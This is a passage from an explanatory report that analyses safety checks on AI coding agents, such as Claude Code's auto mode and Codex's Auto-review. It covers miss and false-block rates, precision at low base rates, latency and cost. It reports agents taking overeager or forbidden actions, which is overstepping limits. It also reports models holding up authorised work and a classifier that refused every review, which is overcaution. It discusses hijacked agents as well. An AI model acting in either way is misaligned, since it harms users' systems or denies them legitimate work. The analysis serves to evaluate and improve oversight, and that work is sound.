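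Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, none proposed a forbidden action. The added rules came from the answer key, so these results are a best case. Still, they suggest that a clearer request can reduce both kinds of error, whereas a stricter checker usually reduces misses but increases false blocks.

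Some of Codex's remaining misses depend on what counts as an error. In one run, Auto-review rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Yang and colleagues count these 16 approvals as misses because the user hadn't permitted the actions. But OpenAI's policy can allow medium-risk actions, so OpenAI may have intended some of these approvals.

*DelegationBench* (2026) cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which models held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

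### False alarms over a session

Suppose a session has 200 harmless calls, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

With a sample of 10,000 calls, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.29% to 0.54%, so the chance could be anywhere from 45% to 66%.

At the same rate, 26 independent harmless calls per session would produce at least one false denial in about 10% of sessions, which matches the share of sessions in which Gusto saw denials. Longer sessions could produce the same share if false denials clustered in the same sessions. Gusto's figure isn't enough to determine the false positive rate, because it includes correct denials and Gusto doesn't report the number of calls per session.

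The number of tasks that false alarms interrupt depends partly on how the alarms cluster. In Liu's data, AgentDojo's 97 tasks produce 339 tool results, or about 3.5 per task. The ProtectAI classifier that flagged 30.1% of harmless results would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, close to the 71% expected if its errors were independent. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more results, 31.9%, but would have stopped only 53.6% of tasks, well below the 74% expected from independent errors, because more of its false alarms fell within the same tasks. An operator should therefore measure interrupted tasks directly instead of calculating them from the rate per call.

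### When dangerous calls are rare

If π is the share of calls that are dangerous, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous, and the check has 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate. In a million calls, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

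| Dangerous calls | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

These shares of dangerous calls are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't published the actual share. The calculation also assumes that the recall measured on 52 overeager actions applies to all dangerous calls.

At 2% precision, the check makes about 48 false blocks for each dangerous call it stops. Most developers should accept that if a false block leads only to one retry and a dangerous call could delete a database. It would be much harder to accept if a person had to investigate every block.

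Most tests don't show this effect because attacks are far more common in them than in ordinary use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal cases. They also ran AlignmentCheck's prompt with Llama 3.3 70B on recorded AgentDojo sessions. It separated hijacked sessions from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 9.6%, or about nine false alerts for every real one. They tested it without PromptGuard and with a different model from Meta's default, so the full LlamaFirewall might do better.

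*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives a similar result for a trained injection classifier. Its precision fell from 89.3% when one text in ten contained an injection to 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000, although its error rates stayed the same.

### Nine misses in 52 cases

If Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were a random sample of similar ones, a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the miss rate of

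(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96. The result is about 9% to 30%. In the example with 100 dangerous calls, between 9 and 30 would get through. The uncertainty hardly changes the precision, which stays around 2% because the false blocks vastly outnumber the correct ones.

The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for changes in the classifier's answers between runs, which can be large. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

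Auto-review missed 9.7% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions, which is just inside the interval for auto mode. Even if the two tests had used the same kind of cases, 52 would be too few to show that Auto-review was better.

### What a false block costs

A false block in Anthropic's auto mode usually results in one retry. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Some of those denials were correct, so the figure doesn't measure recovery from false alarms alone.

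In *TACT-Bench* (2026), harmless episodes almost always failed when the agent couldn't recover from a false alarm. One of the defences tested, Policy-Guard, held back 175 authorised calls until the agent completed a required step, such as getting the user's confirmation. It never approved another 147 authorised calls, which occurred in 101 harmless episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed. Some would have failed anyway, since total failures rose by only 83, from 91 to 174.

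Explaining a denial may help the agent recover. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls against a formal policy. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without these checks, 70.9% when denials came with feedback and 68.9% when they didn't. Only the drop without feedback was statistically significant. The two-point benefit of feedback is a rough estimate because the effect varied by model.

A second review can remove false alarms before they reach the agent, but the share it removes varies widely. Auto mode's second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a reviewing model cleared only 23 of 73 false alarms, and about a third of harmless tasks still had a flagged call.

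Requiring a second reviewer's approval can reduce misses but increase false alarms. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,215 access requests. Adding a second model removed the first model's only wrong approval, but it also rejected 171 of the 767 lawful requests.

Some blocks result from unreadable answers rather than a model's judgement. Jing and colleagues asked a small model for structured reviews of 80 lawful and 80 forbidden operations. No forbidden operation ran, but only ten lawful ones did, because the software couldn't read most of the model's answers and blocked the operations by default. When the researchers forced the answers into a valid format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden ones.

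Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched Claude Code's classifier to Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on AgentDojo rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

### When users switch the check off

Jing and colleagues warn that repeated false denials may lead users to disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions. They didn't measure this, but users have responded similarly to Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

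A stricter check can therefore protect users less. Using only auto mode's first stage would cut the miss rate for overeager actions from 17% to 6.6%. But at that stage's false positive rate of 8.5%, a session of 200 harmless calls would have about 17 false blocks, close to the 20 blocks at which auto mode pauses. With both stages, the same session would average fewer than one false block.

Suppose everyone kept the two-stage check on, and dangerous actions were spread evenly over all work. The first stage alone stops 93.4% of dangerous actions while it is on, and the two-stage check stops roughly 83%. Because 93.4% × 0.89 is also roughly 83%, the first stage alone would stop more only if users switched it off for less than about 11% of their work. Nobody has measured how many users would switch off a check with as many false alarms as the first stage alone produces.

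### Delay and computing cost

Even a check that makes no mistakes takes time and computing power. The figures below come from different agents, models and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Added delay | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (tool-call patterns) | 8.3 milliseconds per call | No model call |
| PromptGuard 2 | 19.3 milliseconds per text | One small classifier |
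| DataFilter | About 0.5 seconds per task | A model with 8 billion parameters |
| ToolFence | 4 seconds per task | Not published |
| AlignmentCheck | 9 seconds per task | About twice the tokens |
| Caper | 3.2 seconds per approval, plus 0.5 for an allowed command | $0.019 per task |
| Sanitizer | 3.3 times the running time | 2.7 times the output tokens |
| CaMeL | 75 seconds per task | 2.8 times the input tokens |
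| ClawGuard | Not published | About 5% more tokens |

The main difference in speed is between patterns or small classifiers, which take milliseconds, and large models, which usually take seconds. A large model's speed depends on how much text it generates as well as how much it processes. The Sanitizer is slow even though Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it used only about half as many input tokens as an undefended agent. That figure probably counts only the Sanitizer's own calls, not the agent's.

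Running a command before approving it doesn't have to add much delay. Wu and colleagues found that Caper's approver took about as long with a report of the command's effects as without one, and each task cost only $0.002 more.

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how much delay auto mode and Auto-review add, but both designs avoid most of the slow checks. Auto mode does this with a short first stage, and Codex leaves most actions to the sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode's extra token use is small, and in August it stopped charging for those tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.
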